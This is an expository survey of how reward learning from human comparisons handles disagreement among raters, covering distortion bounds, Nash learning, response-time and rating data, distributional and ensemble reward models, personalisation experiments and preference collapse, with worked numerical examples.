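The two populations in the housing example are one case of a general result. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that a developer has unlimited anonymous choices on every pair and that each rater always picks the answer with the higher utility. They prove that any method of turning those choices into scores will, for some population, rank the answers differently from average utility. This happens because such raters make the same choice whether the gap in utility is 1 or 6.

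Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who don't always make the same choice when shown the same pair. Their theorem assumes at least two answers, at least two types of rater, and a choice probability that changes continuously with the utility gap, as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. Under these conditions, the ranking by average utility is impossible to learn without information about who made which choice. Anonymous data may still yield the correct ranking for some populations, such as those whose utilities all vary around the average in the same way, but a developer can't tell from that data whether the population is one of them.

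The cause is the curve that connects gaps to choices. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem would disappear if the curve were a straight line. If each unit of utility raised the chance of choosing an answer by 5 percentage points, the majority would choose Y 55% of the time and the minority 20% of the time, or 48% overall. That is 2 points below half, exactly what an average gap of −0.4 would produce. But a probability can't rise in a straight line indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%.

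Anonymous choices also don't show how much raters differ from one another. If raters choose two answers equally often, every rater may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer the first and half the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a mixture of the two is also possible.

This matters to a developer who cares about more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that minimise a loss, as nearly all practical ones do, can't use anonymous data to reliably estimate even the variance of the gap in worth between two answers.

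### How other answers reveal some intensity

A Borda score does take some account of intensity, but only through choices that involve other answers. Suppose raters never waver and the developer adds four answers to X and Y. The 80% rank Y first, X second, and the four new answers below them. The 20% rank X first, the four new answers next, and Y last. Out of five possible wins, Y averages 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 and X averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2. X now has the higher Borda score, although Y still beats it by 80% to 20% in a direct comparison.

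X and Y would tie if there were three extra answers, and Y would win if there were two, even though nobody's utilities would change. The result depends on how many of the available answers each group ranks between X and Y.

### How much welfare a method can lose

If a method can't be sure of finding the best answer, a developer will want to know how bad its mistake can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by the distortion of a method:

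distortion = highest attainable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best answer, and a distortion of 3 that it may achieve only a third of what was possible. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every rater chooses between two answers with probability σ(η × gap). The number η, the same for everybody, says how sharply choices follow utility.

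The housing example fits this framework if we divide its gaps by 6 and set η to 6. If each rater values the worse answer at 0, Y has an average utility of 0.13 and X has 0.20. A developer who picks Y because it gets most of the choices therefore ends up with an average utility lower than X's by a factor of 1.5.

In a worse population, with η still at 6, 22.6% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 77.4% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair, so the special answer can't be identified from their choices. Yet its average utility is 0.226, compared with 0.077 for any other answer, a ratio of 2.9. If there are many answers, any method that has only one comparison per rater will almost certainly fail to pick the special one.

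Gölz and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

which is close to η/2 once η is large. Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves exactly this. For Bradley-Terry reward learning the distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the expression above.

| η | Chance of picking the better answer when the gap is 1 | Nash learning, the best possible | Upper bound for a reward model |
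|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.01 | 9.09 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

The guarantee for Nash learning follows from one inequality. Write U for average utility. For any policy and the best answer,

(share preferring the policy's answer) − ½ ≤ η × (L × U(policy) − ℓ × U(best))

Here L is 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ is (σ(η) − ½)/η, the average slope between a gap of zero and the largest possible gap. Nothing beats the Nash policy on average, so the left side is at least zero and U(best)/U(policy) is at most L/ℓ. When η is 6, this bound is 0.25/0.083, or about 3. The ratio L/ℓ measures how much more a small gap counts, per unit of utility, than a large one. A reward model's top answer is guaranteed to do well only against an average opponent, so the proof has to use that opponent as an intermediate step. It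 therefore applies the inequality twice, which is why the upper bound is a square.

The guarantees get worse as raters choose more reliably, because inconsistency in their choices carries information about intensity. If a rater picks the better answer 60% of the time when it is slightly better and 90% of the time when it is much better, those rates indicate the size of the difference. A rater who always picks the better answer gives no such indication. When η is small, the relevant part of the curve is nearly straight, and counting choices comes close to adding up utilities.

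Nash learning's advantage lies in the worst case. With only X and Y to choose from, it would pick Y as well.

### When raters compare answers that the model seldom writes

The table assumes that training can move the language model to any answer, but developers usually limit how far it can move from its starting point. When they do, Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the same limit, but a reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

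Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers, A, B and C. In a version with η at 10, nearly all raters value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 0.03% of raters value B at 1 and the other two at 0. The starting model almost always writes A or B, but C appears 20,000 times as often as either in the comparison data. Raters choose A over B 73% of the time, but almost all the evidence about A and B comes from comparisons with C, which both nearly always lose. B loses slightly less often, because 0.03% of raters prefer it to C, and so gets the higher score. Training moves the model from A to B, although A's average utility is 0.1 and B's is 0.0003.

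*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the extreme mismatch in this example causes the exponential loss. A developer can avoid this loss by having raters compare answers in the proportions in which the starting model writes them, and by capping extreme scores. The reward model's distortion is then of order η, which is the best any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. Public leaderboards are at greater risk, according to Gölz and colleagues, because Chatbot Arena fits the same model to its votes but shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others.

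### What richer data would add

These limits apply to single, anonymous choices. Developers could collect other kinds of data, but each kind is evidence of how strongly raters care only if its own conditions are met.

| What the developer collects | What it can establish | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons from the same rater | How much raters differ, or the whole distribution of their preferences | Utilities depend on known features in a simple way, and all raters have the same total amount at stake |
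| The best of three answers | Whether raters who like one answer also like another | A random utility model describes the choices |
| Response times | The average gap, even from one choice per anonymous rater | Everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding |
| Ratings | The average rating of each answer | Everyone uses the scale in the same way |
| Rater or group identifiers | The gap within each group | Members of a group are alike, and one group's unit equals another's |

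### Two comparisons or a ranking of three

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results for two comparisons. It assumes that a rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the squares of each rater's weights add up to 1. With two features, detail and warmth, each rater's weights can be drawn as a direction on a compass. A rater whose direction is north cares only about getting more detail, east only about more warmth, and south only about less detail. The change in features from the first answer to the second also has a direction, and the rater picks the second answer if that direction is within 90° of their own.

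Suppose one population is spread evenly around the compass, while in another half the raters cluster around north and the other half, in mirror image, around south. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair, so one comparison per rater can't distinguish them. But if each rater judges two pairs, whose directions lie 30° either side of north, practically everyone in the polarised population picks the more detailed answer both times or neither time, compared with only two-thirds of the evenly spread population. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights.

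They also prove that a single comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility, provided two assumptions hold. The first is that all raters have the same total weight, so someone who hardly cares about the housing paragraph must care more about something else, and choices on other pairs will show what it is. The second is that the developer can produce a pair of answers that differ in any desired direction. Shirali and colleagues reach the opposite result because they allow any utilities, so some raters can have more at stake overall than others. Fixing the total weight rules out that difference between people by assumption.

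Without such assumptions, two comparisons from each rater provide only a partial correction. If the raters in the housing example judged the same pair twice, their choices would match 68% of the time. In the population where everyone favours Y by 0.345, the choices would match 51% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use such information to estimate the variance of the gap and adjust the training loss. Their formula is an approximation for modest differences between raters. In the housing example, it gives a variance of about 1.5 even if the developer knows the average gap, while the true variance is 7.84.

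The developer also needs a rule that uses this information. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds with two or more comparisons per rater, for every rule that never chooses an answer that loses to each of the others by a majority. Most rules that people find attractive have this property. To do better, a rule must sometimes choose an answer like X, which most of the votes went against.

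Other papers appear to require more than two comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that it takes rankings of three or more responses to identify different annotators' preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes a similar conclusion to Chidambaram and coauthors, who find that binary labels can mix up the preferences of different subpopulations unless the developer adds structure or richer feedback.

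Much of the conflict arises because "two" counts comparisons while "three" counts answers. A rater who compares A with B and then B with C has judged three answers. If the rater is consistent and picks A and then B, those choices reveal the ranking ABC. If other raters judge the other combinations, the developer learns how common each of the six possible rankings is. Raters need to rank three answers only if the alternative is a set of comparisons that nobody can link to a rater.

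The best-of-three format works for the same reason, since a rater who picks one answer from three judges it against both others at once. Suppose two answers are warm and one is blunt. In one population, half the raters prefer both warm answers to the blunt one, the other half prefer the blunt one, and no one prefers either warm answer to the other. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but when raters pick the best of three, the blunt answer wins 50% of the time in the first and 33% in the second. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that best-of-three choices can identify such correlations in how raters value different answers, and that pairwise choices can't.

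Rankings still don't tell a developer how far a rater's favourite is ahead of the next answer.

### Response times

Response times are more direct evidence of how strongly raters care. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a rater's impression of the two answers moves up and down at random while drifting towards the one the rater prefers, at a speed equal to the utility gap. The rater decides when the impression reaches a boundary at distance b on either side. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but larger gaps also produce faster decisions. In the housing example, the model implies that the 20% take a little over a third as long to decide as the others. If everyone favoured Y by 0.345, the two groups would not differ in this way.

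Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, which is large for very fast choices. They make the weight positive if the rater chose Y and negative if the rater chose X, and prove that the average of these signed weights approaches the average utility gap. This works even if every rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. The developer can estimate b from the same data.

The proof requires the boundary to be the same for everybody. If it differs, a rater who decides quickly out of impatience can look like one with strong feelings, and the problem of comparing people returns. Differences in reading speed also affect response times, and reading page-long answers could easily take up most of the recorded time, although the paper discusses adjustments for time not spent deciding. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on an existing experiment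 in which people chose between rewards at different times. There it did as well as a version that was given the boundary in advance, while the estimate from choices alone stayed biased. No one can yet repeat the test on standard preference data for language models, because those datasets don't include response times.

### Ratings and degrees of preference

A developer could also ask raters to score answers numerically. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares fit to utilities converges to their average, whatever the hidden differences between raters. But utilities are hard to get from ratings, because the same person may rate identical answers very differently. Raters may also exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can already gain influence under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. A rating scale makes this easier, since a rater only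 has to give the highest and lowest scores.

A coarse scale can miss intensity even when raters answer honestly. Suppose raters in the housing example can call an answer slightly better, worth 1 point, or clearly better, worth 2. The majority call Y slightly better and the minority call X clearly better. The average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in favour of Y, when the true average is 0.4 in favour of X, because a gap of 6 scores only twice as much as a gap of 1.

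Degrees of preference are still useful. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded comparison per rater, which records whether the preference exceeds a fixed threshold, can replace two ordinary comparisons, provided that their other assumptions hold and every rater means the same thing by "strongly".

### Knowing who made each choice

If the dataset identifies each rater's group, the developer can estimate the two groups' gaps separately. The majority choose Y 73% of the time, which gives a gap of 1, and the minority choose it 0.25% of the time, which gives a gap of −6. The weighted average is the correct −0.4. Large gaps are hard to measure, though. In 100 choices by minority raters, there is a 78% chance that none goes to Y, in which case the best-fitting gap is infinite.

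Shirali and colleagues found a way to train a policy on the correct average without fitting separate models. Their method needs a label from every type of rater on each pair, and it trains only on the pairs where all types agree. Suppose five raters judge X and Y, four from the majority and one from the minority. When all five agree, the odds that they chose Y over X are exp(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 6), or exp(−2), so 88% of unanimous panels choose X. The exponent is five times the average gap. But fewer than 6 panels in 1,000 are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every training loss of this kind that reaches the right answer must discard all the pairs on which raters disagree.

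They tested the idea by relabelling a real set of chatbot answers as if three types of user preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A standard reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels matched it on 93.9%. Their more practical suggestion is to fit a reward model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation and storage.

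A developer who knows users' groups can also give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that gives every group the best possible distortion bound at the same time, even if the groups overlap and each person makes only one comparison. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the model is free to give them, the loss for that group approaches zero. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the bound is no better than for a single policy for everybody.

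Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one choice per person. For the group that each method served worst, the best single policy would have given 28% more utility than Nash learning did, and 8% more than the group-based method did. Both losses are small compared with the theoretical worst cases, but choosing the wrong coffee also matters less than leaving out the paragraph on housing aid.

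## Keeping disagreement in the model instead of averaging it away

Fitting several reward models takes more computation than fitting one, and sometimes has no benefit. If an answer gives the tenant the wrong notice period, nearly every rater who notices will reject it, so a single score represents their judgments well. Agreement also depends on the task. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that an average of 84% of raters sided with the majority when they compared summaries of Reddit posts. In MultiPref, a dataset of general chatbot answers, the average was 63%.

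A developer may also have no practical alternative to using one policy for everybody. In many products, the developer can't tell what kind of user is asking, and each person may have made too few choices for the developer to learn anything reliable about them. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better anyway when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

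A single score can be the same whether raters are indifferent or evenly split between opposed groups. If half the raters strongly want a blunt answer and half strongly want a warm one, the developer could please both groups by offering both, but the score wouldn't show this.

### How much raters disagree

For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one answer significantly better, slightly better or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, which yields 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2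 diverged.

Some of this disagreement could be carelessness. In conjoint surveys, about one recorded choice in seven may be a mistake. If four raters shared a preference and each reversed it 15% of the time, 48% of pairs would contain a dissenting vote, so the 39% doesn't prove that people want different things. Better evidence comes from pairs where raters significantly preferred opposite answers, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. A rater who wavers between two similar answers is unlikely to call the wrong one significantly better.

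Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the diverging pairs and noted likely causes. One pair could have several. These were the most common:

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
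| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers labelled the same examples, they agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The last row also shows how much the causes depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, so its annotators saw many refusals.

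Four raters are too few to measure a split on any one pair. If a population divides 60 to 40, four random members will all agree 16% of the time. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgements per pair on open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They found that reward models and AI judges tracked human ratings less well where tastes differed, even among answers of similar overall quality. Because they chose requests without a single right answer, their data can't show how common such disagreement is in ordinary use.

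Few datasets contain ratings of the same answers by several people and also record who gave each rating. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the crowdworkers and the screened experts who labelled MultiPref, and finds that the two pools disagree widely on individual pairs, though this doesn't show up in a ranking of only a few models. It makes a similar comparison on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts rated some of the same answers. It could not use PRISM, which assigned each conversation to one participant, so no two people rated the same answers, or HelpSteer2, whose public version leaves out who gave which score.

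Comparison data can also miss disagreement because the answers are too alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose among answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected some of the answers to express contrasting values. People's preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When four answers were sampled from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Without such variety, raters with very different values may make the same choices, and no later modelling can recover the difference.

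### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single reward model but have it output a range of scores for each answer, a method they call distributional preference learning. In the simpler version, the scores for each answer follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's:

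P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula, using ordinary anonymous comparisons. Another version gives each answer a probability for every value on a fixed scale. This allows two peaks, one for raters who love the answer and one for raters who hate it.

Comparisons of a single pair of answers can't reveal the spread in their scores. If the mean scores differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, raters choose the answer with the higher mean 84% of the time. They also do so if the means differ by 2 and both variances are 2. The model has to infer the spread from how each answer fares against many others, and this estimate can't distinguish different tastes from careless rating.

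To measure disagreement across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

An r² near 1 means that the answers explain almost all the variation in scores. The test data came from HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With bell curves, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected the mixture without knowing which instructions each rater had followed.

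A developer can use the spread to be cautious by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its range instead of the middle. With the fixed-scale version trained on the mixed labels, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The share was 25% for an ordinary reward model, so the improvement over that model came entirely from the cautious scoring. This scoring would also penalise any answer that divides raters, including a warm or funny one that most of them like.

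Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models can identify pairs that people disagree about. Their version also uses ties and degrees of preference, and accounts for the tendency of a rater who likes one answer to probably like a similar one. The last column gives the chance that a model ranks a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which annotators agreed. For the Bradley-Terry models, they treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement. Random guessing would score 50% in both columns.

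| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Predicts annotators' choices | Recognises divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 43.8% |
| Bell curves, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| Bell curves, as in Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 61.5% |

The best model loses no accuracy, but 61.5% is too low to rely on for any particular pair. The model might still help a developer decide which pairs to show to more raters. An AI judge is a poor substitute for those raters. In MultiPref, the one that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner about as often when annotators diverged (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%).

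### An ensemble that reproduces a 60/40 split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues use several reward models, each of which ranks the answers in its own way. They call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of models that prefer A equals the share of raters who do. The error to minimise is

average over pairs of (share of models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)²

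Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a warm one. A single model that always picks the majority's answer overestimates the blunt answer's share by 0.4, for a squared error of 0.16. To build an ensemble, the developer first trains one model on the observed shares. If that model picks the blunt answer, the ensemble's prediction is also 0.4 too high. The developer then trains a second model on this error, which pushes it towards the warm answer, and looks for the best weights. Putting 0.6 on the first model and 0.4 on the second reduces the error to zero.

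For one pair, a Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 0.41 would also predict 60%. The ensemble's advantage appears when many pairs have to fit together. The Bradley-Terry fit to the five raters' choices among four answers got all six pairs wrong, but ensembles can get all six right. Here are two that do:

| Ensemble | Weight | Ranking, best answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Blunt negotiate, warm negotiate, blunt refuse, warm refuse |
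| 1 | 40% | Warm refuse, warm negotiate, blunt refuse, blunt negotiate |
| 2 | 20% | Blunt negotiate, warm negotiate, blunt refuse, warm refuse |
| 2 | 40% | Blunt negotiate, warm refuse, warm negotiate, blunt refuse |
| 2 | 40% | Warm negotiate, blunt refuse, warm refuse, blunt negotiate |

Ensemble 1 contains the five raters' actual rankings, two of which put the warm refusal first. Ensemble 2 fits the raters' choices equally well, but none of its rankings does this. A developer who trained one language model on each ranking in Ensemble 2 would never give those two raters their favourite answer. Anonymous comparisons can't show which ensemble is right, so Halpern and colleagues aim only to find one that fits the choices.

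They prove that such an ensemble needn't be large, because the number of models required grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the developer will accept. Finding a perfect ensemble can be computationally intractable, so they add models one at a time. On four datasets, two to four models were often enough to beat the lowest error that any single model could reach by always picking one answer outright, and the gains levelled off at about six. That benchmark doesn't cover a Bradley-Terry model whose predictions the developer reads as percentages, so the ensembles weren't tested against the usual method at its best. One of the four datasets used scores from AI models instead of human raters.

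The method needs no information about who the raters are, but it needs several labels per pair, because with only one, the observed share of raters who prefer a given response is always 0% or 100%.

### Separate models for groups

If the data link each rater's choices together, a developer can look for groups of raters who choose differently. Conjoint researchers have usually split respondents by party, age or education and compared the results. Goplerud, Imai and Pashley (2022), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments*, describe the drawbacks of this approach using an experiment in which 1,407 Americans each chose one immigrant from each of five pairs. The original analysis split the respondents in 13 ways. If those were independent tests with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 49%. Each split also leaves fewer people per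 group and can't show how several traits work together.

Goplerud and colleagues instead let the choices define the groups. In outline, their model is

P(chooses profile 1) = sum over groups of P(belongs to the group) × σ(β · (x₁ − x₂))

where each group has its own weights β, and a respondent's traits influence the chance of belonging to it. The fitting procedure merges attribute values that have similar effects, because there are far more possible profiles than answers. In the immigration experiment, one group of respondents, with a relatively high degree of prejudice, appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries such as Iraq. In the average over all respondents, Iraq was the only country with a clear effect.

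Reward models can be grouped in the same way, and a group's pooled choices provide far more data than one person's. The approach works badly if people don't side with the same group on every topic, since someone may agree with one set of raters on tone and with another on religion. Halpern and colleagues also point to evidence that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

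### What personal models gained

A personal model need not start from nothing. In the method that Kirk and colleagues tested on returning PRISM participants, everyone shares one language model, and each person has 10 learned vectors that the model processes before the prompt, like extra words. Each person's vectors are a weighted mixture of a common stock, so there is little to learn per person. Training minimises

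α × loss with the person's own vectors + (1 − α) × loss with a generic set

where both losses come from direct preference optimisation. New users get the generic set.

The 530 participants compared four versions of a small Llama model without knowing which was which: one with the personal vectors, one trained on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings, one unmodified, and one given a description of the participant in its prompt.

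| Version | Share of first answers picked as best | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled training achieved three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal version's remaining lead, about 1.5 points out of 100, was statistically significant. Participants also ranked the personal version first more often after the conversation, but that difference was not significant. The poor result for descriptions is weak evidence about larger models, which use such information better. Much of that result is also due to length, because the version that used descriptions wrote the shortest answers.

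This is evidence that a short history helps little, but it is only weak evidence against personalisation. PRISM participants averaged about five conversations each, too few for Chen and colleagues to estimate individual tastes well or improve predictions by more than 0.13 percentage points. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that the models' answers in PRISM varied too little in the values they expressed for standard training methods to learn broad differences in people's values. More conversations of the same kind might therefore not have helped much.

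Kirk and colleagues suggest two further explanations. People may share many preferences, which would explain why pooling ratings from dozens of countries helped almost everyone. Or the pooled model may already personalise to some extent, because prompts reveal something about the people who write them. If religious people ask more questions about prayer, a model trained on everyone's ratings will learn to answer those questions the way religious people prefer. One result hints that the personal vectors captured something real. After an adjustment for answer length, the personal version kept a clear advantage over the unmodified model, while the pooled version lost more of its advantage.

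To separate these explanations, researchers could train on 5, 50 and 500 choices from the same people and see whether the personal model's lead grows. Simulated users are not yet accurate enough to replace these choices. Given a participant's profile and that person's four conversations, GPT-4o identified their favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Why training can still remove the variety

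A language model may not reflect a split among raters even if the reward model represents it correctly. Suppose the blunt answer scores 0.41 above the warm one, which matches a 60/40 split. If the developer maximises only the average score, the language model will always give the blunt answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that it would do the same if raters split 51 to 49. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a minority's preference virtually disappears from the model's answers.

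The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents total collapse, but it preserves the split only by luck. The table shows how often the trained model gives the blunt answer:

| Blunt answers before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

Only one of the six results matches the raters. With β at 1, the starting model's habits dominate. Xiao and colleagues blame this influence. When they sampled two answers to a prompt, the starting model typically gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, perhaps because longer texts have much lower probabilities. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the problem to the goal of maximising the average score, whose effect a developer can limit only by tuning the penalty.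 The table shows the first effect down each column and the second along each row.

Stopping training early limits the damage but leaves the target unchanged. Xiao and colleagues change the target. They replace the penalty with a reward for variety:

average score + entropy of π

Entropy is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), which comes to 60% and 40% here. Applying this new target to every possible string of words would also encourage gibberish, so the method uses it only for answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model and keeps the old penalty for the rest.

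In the main test on Llama-2-7B, the mismatch between the language model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, where zero is a perfect match. But in a run with β at 0.1, the version with the best match wrote answers almost twice as long as the version trained the ordinary way, and its text was less predictable, which can mean less fluent. Its entropy was no higher (0.90 compared with 0.92), so a better match to the reward model did not bring more variety overall.

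Matching the split isn't always desirable either. If 60% of users prefer a blunt answer and the model can't tell which ones, giving the blunt answer 60% of the time matches a user's preference with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Always giving the blunt answer would satisfy 60%. Random variety helps mainly when people want several ideas or can ask again.

It is unclear how far real models have collapsed. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8 on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that any answers to the same request will resemble each other and that nobody measured how similar people's answers would be. They also found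 that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and they leave open whether the collapse is real. Even if it is, repetitive answers could come from the original training text as well as from preference training.

### Who chooses the rule

Once a developer has a good model of the disagreement, someone still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose 60% of users are in group P and 40% in group Q, and that we know how much each group values three possible answers:

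| Answer | Group P | Group Q | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Neutral | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Warm | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 3 |

A majority prefers the blunt answer to either alternative. The warm answer has the highest average, and the neutral one gives the worse-off group its highest score. If users choose for themselves, P gets the blunt answer, Q gets the warm one, and the average rises to 7.2.

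The rules also need different information. Counting a majority requires only choices, but using the average or the worse-off group requires values that can be compared between people. Shirali and colleagues show that the choice of rule can change the winner with real opinions. They used a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car, and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each of the four replies. The most negative reply had the highest average. The Borda order put a milder reply first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. A modest change in the comparison distribution changed the winner again.

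Letting users choose avoids much of this for tone or length. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment also found it more acceptable to be asked for judgements or stated preferences (an average of 74 out of 100) than to have what they want inferred from things like demographics or chat history (53). But they also rewarded flattery in the short conversations they rated, so what a user picks today may not serve that user well over months. User choice also doesn't protect other people whom an answer could harm. Halpern and colleagues worry about echo chambers and deliberately keep their ensembles small. For highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's views.

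At present, the developer usually chooses the rule for combining raters' preferences, often without presenting it as a choice. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues describe how fitting a single reward settles trade-offs between competing values while hiding how it does so. A developer could publish the rule, or let users, a representative panel or a regulator choose it. Collecting more comparisons can't settle which rule to use. Even if the developer asked raters which rule they preferred, someone would still have to decide how to combine their answers, such as by majority or by average.
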